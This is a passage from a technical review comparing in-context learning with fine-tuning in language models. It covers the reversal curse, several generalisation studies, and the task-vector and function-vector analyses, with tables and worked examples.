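
1. Write facts or examples that pretraining can't have contained, for instance about invented people or with nonsense words.
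2. Put them in the original model's prompt, and fine-tune a copy of the model on the same text.
3. Ask both models about the data in the form they saw, to check that each has learned them.
4. Ask questions that require reversing, combining or applying the data. Take the wrong options from elsewhere in the same data, so that familiarity doesn't give the answer away.
5. Ask the original model the same questions without the data. It should do no better than chance.

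Several of the studies below put plain statements in the prompt instead of labelled demonstrations, so they test in-context learning in a wider sense than the earlier experiments. The whole-model claim should still apply, because Dai and colleagues' algebra works for any tokens in the prompt.

### One fact, asked backwards

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities. One fact was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training data included 30 versions of it, always with the name before the description. Other facts had the description first, and a third group appeared in both orders in separate sentences, which might have taught the models that such statements can be reversed.

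The experimenters then asked about each fact in both directions. A fine-tuned model should produce the description when given Barrington's name, and the name when given the description.

For the in-context version, an original GPT-3 model read three worked examples of reversal, then the sentence about Barrington, and then the question of who directed the film. The right answer is again "Daphne Barrington". These are the accuracies of the 175-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

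| Order in the data | Fine-tuned, same order | Fine-tuned, reversed | In the prompt, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first (as for Barrington) | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Prompted models reversed the name-first facts perfectly at every size, down to 350 million parameters.

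Berglund and colleagues found no evidence that fine-tuning had moved the model even partway toward the correct answer. They compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random one, in three training runs at each of four model sizes. The random name had the higher average in eleven of the twelve runs, though the difference was never statistically significant. Changing the learning rate and batch size didn't help, and neither did a dataset of 40,000 sentences. Llama-7B failed in the same way, both with ordinary fine-tuning and with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

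The design favours in-context learning. The prompt contained one fact to reverse, so a model could copy the name next to the matching description, while the fine-tuned model had to store 90 facts.

### Why a gradient step runs one way

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient update is to blame, because it depends on predicting the description from the name and not on having to predict the name from the description later. A single linear layer shows the effect. Let $(1, 0)$ stand for the name and $(0, 1)$ for the description, and start with a matrix of zeros. One gradient step on "name, then description", with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1, gives

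$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps the name to the description, but it maps the description to $(0, 0)$. In the dual form, a trained layer's response to a new input depends on that input's dot products with the training inputs, and the dot product of the description and the name is zero.

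A prompted model still has the whole sentence available when the question arrives. Its attention heads can match the film's title in the question to the title in the sentence and retrieve the name. Chlon and Huang describe the context as acting like a weight update whose step sizes the model recomputes for every query, and fine-tuning as a single fixed update made before any query arrives.

The result is strong evidence against the whole-model claim for the procedures that failed, which all trained a GPT-type model to predict the next token of each fact. It says less about the sub-model claim, because a small internal model could generalise in its own way. Suppose that model has a single weight $s$ linking the name and the description in both directions:

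$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & s \\ s & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A gradient step on "name, then description" moves $s$ from 0 to 1, and the matrix then also turns the description into the name. So gradient descent on a suitable small model would pass the reversal test. This doesn't show that a language model contains such a weight, but the test can't rule it out.

### Whole datasets in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave both learners the same information. They put entire training sets in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and also fine-tuned the model on those sets, typically for 200 to 1,000 steps. On the celebrity sentences, the prompted model chose the right name from four nearly every time. The fine-tuned model was almost never right, which is far worse than guessing. It always preferred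 names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, and Barrington's name had appeared only at the beginning. Its near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards familiar endings as well as a missing association.

The gap was smaller on other tasks. One dataset had 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test gave the model two of the three nonsense words and scored six possible statements about them. In this example, the correct statement is "All troff are yomp." The fine-tuned model did better than chance, perhaps because some syllogisms follow the same pattern as ordinary word associations, but the prompted model did much better.

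A larger dataset used 2,200 short articles to describe 110 categories of animals and objects, which were structured like real ones but had nonsense names. Prompting again did better than fine-tuning overall, but by a smaller margin. This time, fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because related facts can help a model infer the answer. For example, reading that eagles have wings gives it some reason to call them birds. Both methods did badly when the training set gave only a category's parent and the model had to work out what else followed from it.

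Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense sharply lowered the prompted model's accuracy, so some of prompting's advantage depends on plausible text. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, plain fine-tuning did better than prompting on some tests, including syllogisms. A theory of how prompting works therefore can't assume that it always generalises better than fine-tuning.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar dependence on size in the Qwen 2.5 models. They used 75 invented news items, each with five questions about its consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x + y) \cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered well when the item was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters struggled even when it was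 in the prompt.

### Rules and resemblance

A learner can also generalise from the same examples by different principles. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, tested this with items that have two features. The first is A or B and the second is X or W. The learner sees three of the four combinations and must label the fourth:

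| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| AX | star |
| AW | star |
| BW | circle |
| BX | ? |

The simplest rule is that the first feature determines the label, which makes BX a circle. A learner that labels items by similarity has no preference, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Small transformers that learned these items through training always answered "circle". Transformers that had learned to use examples in the prompt split evenly between the two labels.

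This looks like a difference between gradient descent and in-context learning, but gradient descent alone can produce both patterns. Take a linear model with one weight per feature, start from zero, and code star as 1 and circle as −1. With each combination shown once, a single full-batch step moves the weights in proportion to

$$(w_A, w_B, w_X, w_W) = (2, -1, 1, 0)$$

so BX scores $-1 + 1 = 0$, a tie. After many steps the model fits all three examples, which requires $w_A + w_X = 1$, $w_A + w_W = 1$ and $w_B + w_W = -1$. The first two equations make $w_X$ equal to $w_W$, so BX scores $w_B + w_X = -1$, a circle. The same algorithm on the same data generalises by resemblance after one step and by the rule after many.

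One would therefore expect an even split in context from either a single gradient step on a small linear model or a lookup. Chan and colleagues showed BW twice as often as the others in their main runs to balance the labels, but they got the same pattern without the repetition.

Their experiment can't settle the whole-model claim for language models, because the transformers that learned by training and those that learned in context were separate networks with different training histories, rather than fine-tuned and prompted copies of one model. The researchers also tested two language models in context, without fine-tuning them, on a version that used words for shapes and colours. The model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while the one with 1 billion went by resemblance. Small transformers trained on sequences that required the rule also followed it in context, so how a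 model generalises from its prompt depends on its training data as well as its architecture.

### Classification with misleading sentences

Fine-tuning compares much better when the new queries call for the same kind of judgement as the examples. Mosbach and colleagues found that prompted and fine-tuned OPT models did about equally well on ordinary test data. The models had learned from 16 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They were also tested on HANS, a set of misleading sentence pairs that share most of their words. One pair is "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". A model that only counts shared words will wrongly predict that the second sentence follows from the first.

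With examples from RTE, fine-tuning beat prompting by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion. At 30 billion, prompting was 2 points ahead, but the difference was not significant. With examples from MNLI, a larger dataset, fine-tuning led by 9 and 8 points at the two smaller sizes and tied with prompting at 30 billion. Fine-tuning also beat prompting at most sizes of Pythia, another model family.

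These gaps arise partly because the prompted models were weak. With the MNLI examples, most of them did about as well on HANS as always giving the more common answer, and only the largest did well, in four runs out of ten. In the other cases, the comparison is between a fine-tuned model that has learned the task and a prompted one that hasn't. The fine-tuned copies also varied a lot with the choice of the 16 examples. Some changed their behaviour on the misleading sentences abruptly after about 75 training steps, so the result depends on when training stops.

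### An invented grammar

In natural-language tests, it is hard to tell what the model already knew. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial languages, in which a set of rules generates strings of symbols. For example, one rule replaces a placeholder with either "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability. The models received up to 1,024 strings, without instructions, and had to infer what makes a string valid. The study covered 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

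The experimenters fine-tuned all the weights for up to 50 passes and kept the weights from the best pass. For prompting, they joined the same strings into one text. They also tried repeating the strings up to 16 times, but this only worsened the results. They measured whether each model assigned higher probability to valid new strings than to near misses, made by adding, deleting or replacing one symbol. The score is the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

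After fine-tuning on about 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. Prompted models varied much more, with averages from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral when given up to 32 strings. At equal numbers of strings, most models scored higher with fine-tuning than with prompting, and the gap widened as the number grew. Prompting scored nearly as high in three models of about 7 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2. Prompting was more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and scored lowest with tokens that the models had rarely seen in pretraining.

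To test generalisation beyond the training language, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar and evaluated the same models on the altered languages. Fine-tuning lost its lead, with the two methods doing equally well on the language with one changed rule and equally badly on the rest. Unlike in the reversals, the training strings imply nothing about the changed rules, so even a perfect learner of the original language should fail.

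Two methods can be equally accurate and still give different answers, so Ghosh and colleagues also correlated the losses from prompting and fine-tuning on identical test strings. The correlation was positive but always below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. If prompting matched their fine-tuning procedure, the correlation should stay close to 1. A positive correlation is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since any two learners may find the same strings hard. Interpreting the fall would again require a ceiling, measured as the correlation between two fine-tuned copies.

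### Where the studies disagree

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found the largest advantage for fine-tuning in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337", which was Paris. The model could then name the city's country and say what people eat there, although no training example contained that information. Other tasks required it to infer the bias of a coin from individual flips or the definition of a function from its outputs. When given the same kind of data in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities and the coins, and did worse than the fine-tuned model on all five tasks.

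Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, reached the opposite conclusion about hidden patterns, such as answers that depend on whether a number is odd or even. Models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters found the patterns much better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning on thousands of times more examples. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that this fine-tuning made only one pass over the data, so it may have been too short.

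The studies gave their learners very different amounts of data:

| Study | In the prompt | For fine-tuning | Better on the new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | One fact and three worked reversals | 3,600 sentences | Prompting |
| Lampinen and colleagues | The same dataset, or an eighth of the largest ones | 69 to 3,600 texts | Prompting, mostly |
| Mosbach and colleagues | 16 examples | The same 16 | Fine-tuning, or neither at 30 billion parameters |
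| Ghosh and colleagues | Up to 1,024 strings, where they fit | The same strings | Neither |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Up to 200 examples | Up to 32,000 | Fine-tuning |

Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped GPT-3.5, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain its result. Treutlein and colleagues chose their tasks to show what fine-tuning can infer, didn't try to improve the prompts, and didn't let the model write out its reasoning. They mention that GPT-4 did better in context.

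The kind of task probably matters more. Prompting does well when one or two statements contain the answer and the model only has to find and rearrange them. Fine-tuning does well when the evidence is spread thinly over many examples, or when the new query needs the same mapping as the old ones. Model size matters too. In several of these studies, prompted models improved with size, and small ones often could not use the prompt at all.

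The whole-model claim predicts that prompting and fine-tuning give the same answers when both use the same data, so a lead for either one counts equally against it. The results disagree about which one leads, but that doesn't help the claim. The Gemini results are the best evidence among those with large gaps, and the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence, judging by how well the data were matched.

### Adding the missing inferences

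Changing the training data largely closes the gap on facts. Lampinen and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to draw conclusions from one document with the rest of the dataset in its prompt. They added its output to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrity sentences, and often better on the nonsense categories.

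Park and colleagues had each model write questions about a news item and answer them with the item in its prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers alone. In the larger models, this nearly matched prompting on mathematics and coding, while fine-tuning on paraphrases was ineffective.

They also found that the model learned almost nothing when the training text contained the news item before each question. This is because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the right answer becomes more probable. If the item raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.98, the gradient on the answer's score shrinks in size from 0.7 to 0.02. So fine-tuning on the whole prompt as one long text may teach the model very little, even though this seems to match most closely what the prompted model read.

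These repairs show that a model's weights can hold the reversed facts, and that gradient descent can put them there when producing them lowers the loss. They don't show that prompting is gradient descent on the original facts, because the model first drew the conclusions in context and the gradient steps then stored them. Fine-tuning on the raw data lacked that first step.

Other repairs change the direction of training. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. It also reports that changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy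 by about 70 points.

A defender of the gradient descent account could respond to these results by proposing that a forward pass takes steps on a loss that works in both directions. That version would pass the reversal test, but it would also have to predict the other results, including that a prompted Gemini model handles syllogisms but gains little on categories it knows only one fact about, and that a smaller version of the same model can lose its advantage.

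## Extracting a task from demonstrations as a vector

In Sia and colleagues' translation experiments, the query's hidden states seemed to encode the task by the middle of the network. The main alternative to the gradient descent account is a more general version of this idea, in which the model compresses the demonstrations into one internal vector that later layers combine with the query to produce the answer.

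Two groups put this forward independently in October 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the vector from a hidden state. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built one from the outputs of attention heads and called it a function vector. Neither paper explains how a model computes the vector from the demonstrations, which leaves room for gradient descent as the method. (Other papers use "task vector" for a difference between two sets of weights, which is where Hendel and colleagues got the name.)

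### Splitting the forward pass in two

Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T([S, x])$ for the model's ordinary output. Hendel and colleagues asked whether this output can be split into two steps:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

The first step, $\mathcal{A}$, computes a vector $\theta$ from the demonstrations alone. The second step, $f$, applies $\theta$ to the query without using the demonstrations. The one-weight model works this way because it needs only the trained weight to make a new prediction, whereas a nearest-neighbour method goes back to the examples for every query.

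Nothing in a transformer enforces such a split, because every layer can attend to both the demonstrations and the query. The experimenters therefore had to enforce it. For the task of naming a country's capital, their procedure goes like this:

1. Pick a layer $L$.
2. Run the model on "France → Paris, Egypt → Cairo, Japan →".
3. Record the hidden state of the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
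4. Run the model on "Peru →" alone, and replace the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ with $\theta$.
5. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the next token is "Lima".

The first prompt ends with a dummy query, Japan. If it had ended with the real query, Peru, the recorded state might already have contained "Lima". Blocking attention to the query would also have kept the query out of the vector, but this led to poor accuracy. The second run contains no demonstrations, so the upper layers can't attend to them.

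If $L$ is too low, the arrow's state does not yet contain much information from the demonstrations. If $L$ is too high, the state already contains the answer to the dummy query. After the final layer, that state alone determines the next token, so inserting it would produce "Tokyo" for every country. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a development set and found that accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models.

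### How well task vectors work

The models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. The 18 tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, and every answer was a single token. Averaged over the tasks, the vectors kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, while the zero-shot runs reached only 10 to 20%. These are some of the results for LLaMA-7B, in per cent:

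| Task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Demonstrations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 28 | 82 | 80 |
| Antonyms | 33 | 74 | 70 |
| Next letter | 3 | 94 | 88 |
| Previous letter | 4 | 52 | 53 |
| Spanish to English | 21 | 68 | 92 |
| Lower to upper case | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| First item of a list | 87 | 98 | 100 |

One vector did as well as the whole prompt on some tasks but failed on others, which the average doesn't show. In Pythia-2.8B, the vector for translating English into Spanish reached 26% accuracy, compared with 76% for ordinary prompting and 10% zero-shot.

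Hendel and colleagues also extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA-7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors for each task formed a separate cluster. This suggests that the vector depends more on the task than on the particular examples. But the clusters are weak evidence that later layers use the vector, because a hidden state can identify a task without being able to make the model do it. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, trained simple classifiers to recognise the task from a token's hidden state. The classifiers were almost perfect on all the formatting tokens in the prompt, but when the researchers inserted those tokens' states into a zero-shot run, only the state of the colon just before the answer reliably restored the task.

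### Inserting one task into a prompt for another

In an ordinary prompt, the upper layers can attend to the demonstrations, so they might not depend on the vector. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and replaced the last arrow's hidden state with the vector for another task that took the same kind of input.

| Demonstrations (task A) | Inserted vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no insertion | Accuracy on B, with insertion |
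|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly performed task B, although the demonstrations of task A were still in its context. For these tasks, the upper layers evidently rely on the information gathered at the arrow token by layer $L$.

The second row is weaker evidence than the other two. Replacing the arrow's state also erases the information about task A stored there, and LLaMA-7B returns the first item of a list 87% of the time with no demonstrations, so the model may have gone back to its default. Inserting the arrow's state from a zero-shot run would test this. If the model then chose the first item as often as it did with the vector for task B, that vector would have added nothing. This explanation doesn't work for upper case or "-ing" forms, which LLaMA-7B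 never produced zero-shot.

### Building a vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged the hidden state of the last token over many antonym prompts and added this average to the hidden state in a zero-shot run. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a stronger vector, they turned to the attention heads. Their procedure for capitals is as follows:

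1. Run the model on 100 correct prompts with ten demonstrations each. For every head $j$ in every layer $\ell$, average the output at the last token. Call the average $\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$, where $t$ is the task.
2. Make prompts with shuffled labels, such as "France → Cairo, Egypt → Paris, Peru →".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. Measure how much this raises the probability of "Lima":

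$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

4. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and rank the heads by it.
5. Add up the average outputs of the top heads $\mathcal{H}$ to get the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{H}} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

6. Run the model on "Peru →" and add $v_t$ to the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer.

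Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If "Lima" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.15 after the replacement, the head scores 0.05. This is a high score, since the best head averaged about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. No head therefore restores a task by itself.

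Todd and colleagues ranked GPT-J's 448 attention heads on 18 tasks and kept the top 10. They kept 20 heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 in the largest Llama 2. Within each model, the chosen heads are the same for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and capitals differ only in the heads' average outputs. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, which fits what Wang, Li and colleagues found about label words. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) later scored heads in the same way on 37 tasks.

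The shuffled prompt is a good baseline because it still shows that the answers are capital cities, so a head that only conveys the kind of answer adds little and scores low. Such a head would score higher against a zero-shot baseline.

The two methods differ in several ways that affect their accuracy figures:

| | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Last token's hidden state at one layer | Average outputs of 10 to 100 heads from various layers |
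| Correct prompts per vector | 1 | 100 |
| Insertion | Replaces the hidden state | Adds to the hidden state |
| Layer | Best on a development set | About a third of the way up |
| Queries that count | All | Those the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations |

### Function vectors across models and tasks

Todd and colleagues averaged the accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, country capitals, capitalising a word, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. They added the vector at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in Llama 2.

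| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

On 34 further tasks, the vectors reached 46.1% zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. These figures cover only queries that the model got right with ten demonstrations, so a figure of 57.5% means that the model also got a little over half of those queries right with the vector alone. Including the other queries changed the results little.

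The vectors worked much better in shuffled prompts than zero-shot. A shuffled prompt supplies the format and the kind of answer, so the vector must lack some of what demonstrations provide, at least in the smaller models. The gap was far wider for the averaged hidden state, which reached 79.5% with shuffled labels and 9.5% zero-shot in GPT-J. Todd and colleagues made that comparison at layer 9, but their 24.3% on antonyms came from layer 12, so the averaged state might have scored higher at a different layer.

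Results also varied by task. In one set of zero-shot runs, the vector for capitals reached 83.2%, the one for antonyms 48.2% and the one for past tenses 19.7%. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, athletes' sports, lowercasing a first letter and sentiment had little effect. The sentiment task used SST-2, a set of film reviews that appears in nearly every test of the gradient descent account. Researchers have mostly tested the two accounts on different kinds of task, so their successes are hard to compare.

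### Using a vector in unfamiliar text

If a function vector represents a task, it should work in text very different from the prompts it came from. Todd and colleagues first tested the vectors in GPT-J with 20 other prompt templates. The vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so they worked much better with some templates than with others.

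They then added the vectors to the model's hidden states as it continued ordinary sentences:

| Sentence | Vector | Without vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | Antonym | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | Antonym | 2.4% | 52.7% |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | Capital | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| When you think of x, | Capital | 7.4% | 72.4% |

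When asked where to go in Italy, GPT-J recommended Florence without the vector and Rome with it. The second row is the most striking because the antonym vector overrode the sentence. Without the vector, GPT-J gave "wrong" as a synonym for "erroneous", and with it, GPT-J gave "correct".

This scoring is more lenient than the earlier scoring because an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, or ten for capitals. The researchers also added the vector again at every new token, so the figures don't show how long the effect of a single insertion lasts.

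Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested transfer between templates on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average hidden state with demonstrations minus the average without them. For each of 12 tasks, Nadaf extracted a vector with one template and used it with seven others. On the best tasks, accuracy fell by less than 10 points. But the templates contained wording such as "What is the antonym of", so a prompt without demonstrations already stated the task. Transfer between such templates is easier than transfer to a prompt containing only a word and an arrow.

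### Adding vectors to combine tasks

Todd and colleagues also asked whether vectors could be added and subtracted like components of a task. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to name its capital and a third is to copy the last item. The three vectors combine into one for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last country:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

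The subtraction should cancel "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". With this vector, the model should answer "Paris". Here are the accuracies for two such combinations, this time over all queries, in per cent:

| Task on the last item | Model | Ten demonstrations | Function vector from demonstrations | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | GPT-J | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capital | Llama 2 13B | 86 | 73 | 37 |
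| Capital | Llama 2 70B | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| French translation | GPT-J | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| French translation | Llama 2 13B | 75 | 32 | 12 |
| French translation | Llama 2 70B | 84 | 13 | 17 |

For capitals, the combined vector beat the demonstrations in two models and did badly in the third. It never worked for French. Todd and colleagues suggest that combining vectors works when choosing a word and transforming it involve separate mechanisms. That may be right, but their results give no way to predict when combining vectors will work.

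### Choosing the layer

Both methods depend on the choice of layer. Using a fixed layer can make a good vector look useless, while reporting the best layer on the test queries overstates the vector's accuracy. Suppose a vector has a true accuracy of 50% at each of 20 layers, and the test uses 50 queries. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would score about 63% by chance. The real inflation would be smaller because neighbouring layers tend to err together.

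Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the layer on separate data, as did Li, Campbell and colleagues, who used 50 development queries per task. Nadaf searched over every layer and eight or more strengths and reported the best accuracy, so Nadaf's figures are probably somewhat high.

If a task vector often produces the answer to its dummy query instead of the correct one, its layer is too high. Function vectors lose their effect about two thirds of the way up the network. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors trigger computation in later layers, because vectors that added the answer directly would also work at the top.

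### Vectors that carry only the possible answers

A vector can raise accuracy without representing the task. Suppose that after "Peru →" the model gives "the" a probability of 0.30, "Lima" 0.03 and "Paris" 0.002. A vector that adds 3 to the score of every capital city multiplies each city's probability by about 20 before rescaling, so "Lima" rises to 0.60 and "Paris" to 0.04, while "the" stays at 0.30. The vector contains only a list of capitals, but the model answers correctly because its weights already link Peru to Lima.

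Todd and colleagues checked whether function vectors are just lists of likely answers by reading them through the model's output matrix, which turns a hidden state into scores for words. The vector for capitals gave high scores to Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built new vectors that matched only the 100 most probable words of each original. For antonyms, the new vector reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original, so the original holds much more than a list. For capitals, it reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2%, so a list of cities may account for a good part of the effect. The size of that part is uncertain because the 58.1% had a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

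In a second check, with "South Africa" as the query, the vector for capitals raised the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7 but that of "London" by only 1.3. A vector that simply promoted a list of capitals would have raised both equally. But the first tokens of "Johannesburg", "Durban" and "Cape Town" also rose by about 4 each, so the vector seems to favour cities in the right country, and the model may use its own knowledge to pick the capital from among them.

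Antonyms also rule out the simple explanation that the vector is a fixed offset between word vectors. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", then adding it twice would change nothing, so $2v = 0$ and $v$ would be zero.

The cleanest control is a pair of tasks with the same inputs and the same possible answers, such as giving the next letter and giving the previous letter, because a list of those inputs or answers wouldn't distinguish the tasks. In LLaMA-7B, the task vectors for both worked about as well as ordinary prompting, although the model almost never solved either task zero-shot. Todd and colleagues found the same with a wider set of sequences. Given "Sunday", GPT-J answered "Monday" with the next-item function vector and "Saturday" with the previous-item one.

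### Tasks the model can already do

LLaMA-7B's vector for the first item of a list reached 98% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, but a vector with no effect would have reached 87%. It is better to report the share of the improvement that the vector recovers:

$$\frac{\text{vector} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{prompted} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

The ratio is 85% for the task of giving the first item of a list and 60% for the upper-case task. It becomes unstable when the prompted model barely beats the zero-shot one, so such tasks should be left out. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly counts a task vector as formed only if its accuracy is close to that of ordinary prompting and higher than that of zero-shot.

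A model with low zero-shot accuracy on a task may be able to do it well but fail to recognize that the prompt calls for it. In Nadaf's experiments, the correlation between zero-shot accuracy and success with the vector was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. The vector for finding a broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", reached 90.2% in Gemma 2 and 8.5% in Llama 3.1. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

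These experiments mostly test what Pan, Gao and colleagues call task recognition. None of Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks used arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so their results don't show whether a single vector can encode a mapping that the model has to learn from the prompt.

### One-word answers

Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with single-token answers. Todd and colleagues allowed longer answers but usually scored only the first token. Scoring only the first token can count a wrong answer as correct, since the capitals of Costa Rica and El Salvador both begin with "San". It also doesn't show whether the vector's effect lasts beyond that token.

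Li, Campbell and colleagues repeated Hendel and colleagues' method on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and also tested longer answers. The method still worked on most simple tasks, and vectors from prompts with more demonstrations restored more accuracy. For tasks with several answers, they inserted the vector once, at the colon before the first answer, and scored each answer separately. The vector's effect lasted through the whole output on some tasks, including certain tasks that apply one operation to a list, but on others accuracy fell from one answer to the next. When the demonstrations called for a different operation on each word, the vector carried only the first operation. Information about the later operations appeared at the commas between answers, though inserting the commas' states alone did not fully restore the task either.

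Even with short answers, task vectors did poorly on two tasks that required counting how many of three words were colours or fruits. With 32 demonstrations, they recovered less than half of the accuracy of ordinary prompting at every model size, although the prompted models improved substantially as demonstrations were added. Task vectors also did poorly on these tasks in Qwen3 models. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that they are also weak on mappings that run both ways, such as swapping upper and lower case.

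This kind of failure could occur because the model spreads the task over several tokens or layers, or because it holds the task in one place but the insertion overwrote other information it needs. Li, Campbell and colleagues also tried function vectors, which are added to the hidden state instead of replacing it, but the counting tasks remained difficult. Overwriting is therefore the less likely cause, though inserting vectors at several layers at once might still work.

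## Testing task vectors against the gradient descent account

Both accounts could be true, because a model could compute a task vector by gradient descent. Hendel and colleagues left open how models compute the vector. The trained weight of 1.8 in the one-weight model, for example, is in effect a task vector with one entry.

Procedures other than gradient descent would also produce a summary. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examined small transformers trained on Markov chains, which are sequences where each symbol depends only on the one before. The task vectors in these models encoded a posterior, meaning the probability of each training chain given the sequence so far. Such a model picks among the tasks it was trained on. Suppose those tasks are only $y = x$ and $y = 3x$, and the prompt shows $x = 2$, $y = 10$. The model will settle on $y = 3x$,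 even if the prompt contains many such demonstrations. Gradient descent would move the weight from 1 to 2.6 in one step, and eventually to 5.

The vector account conflicts with the algebra of Dai and colleagues. In their formula, the demonstrations change the weights separately in every layer, and only through the attention from the query's last token to the demonstrations in that layer. That token therefore attends directly to the demonstrations throughout the network, and a summary never replaces them.

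### Cutting the query off from the demonstrations

An experimenter can separate the two with the test that Sia and colleagues ran on translation, which blocks attention to the demonstrations from some layer $\ell$ upwards. This takes one extra term in the attention formula:

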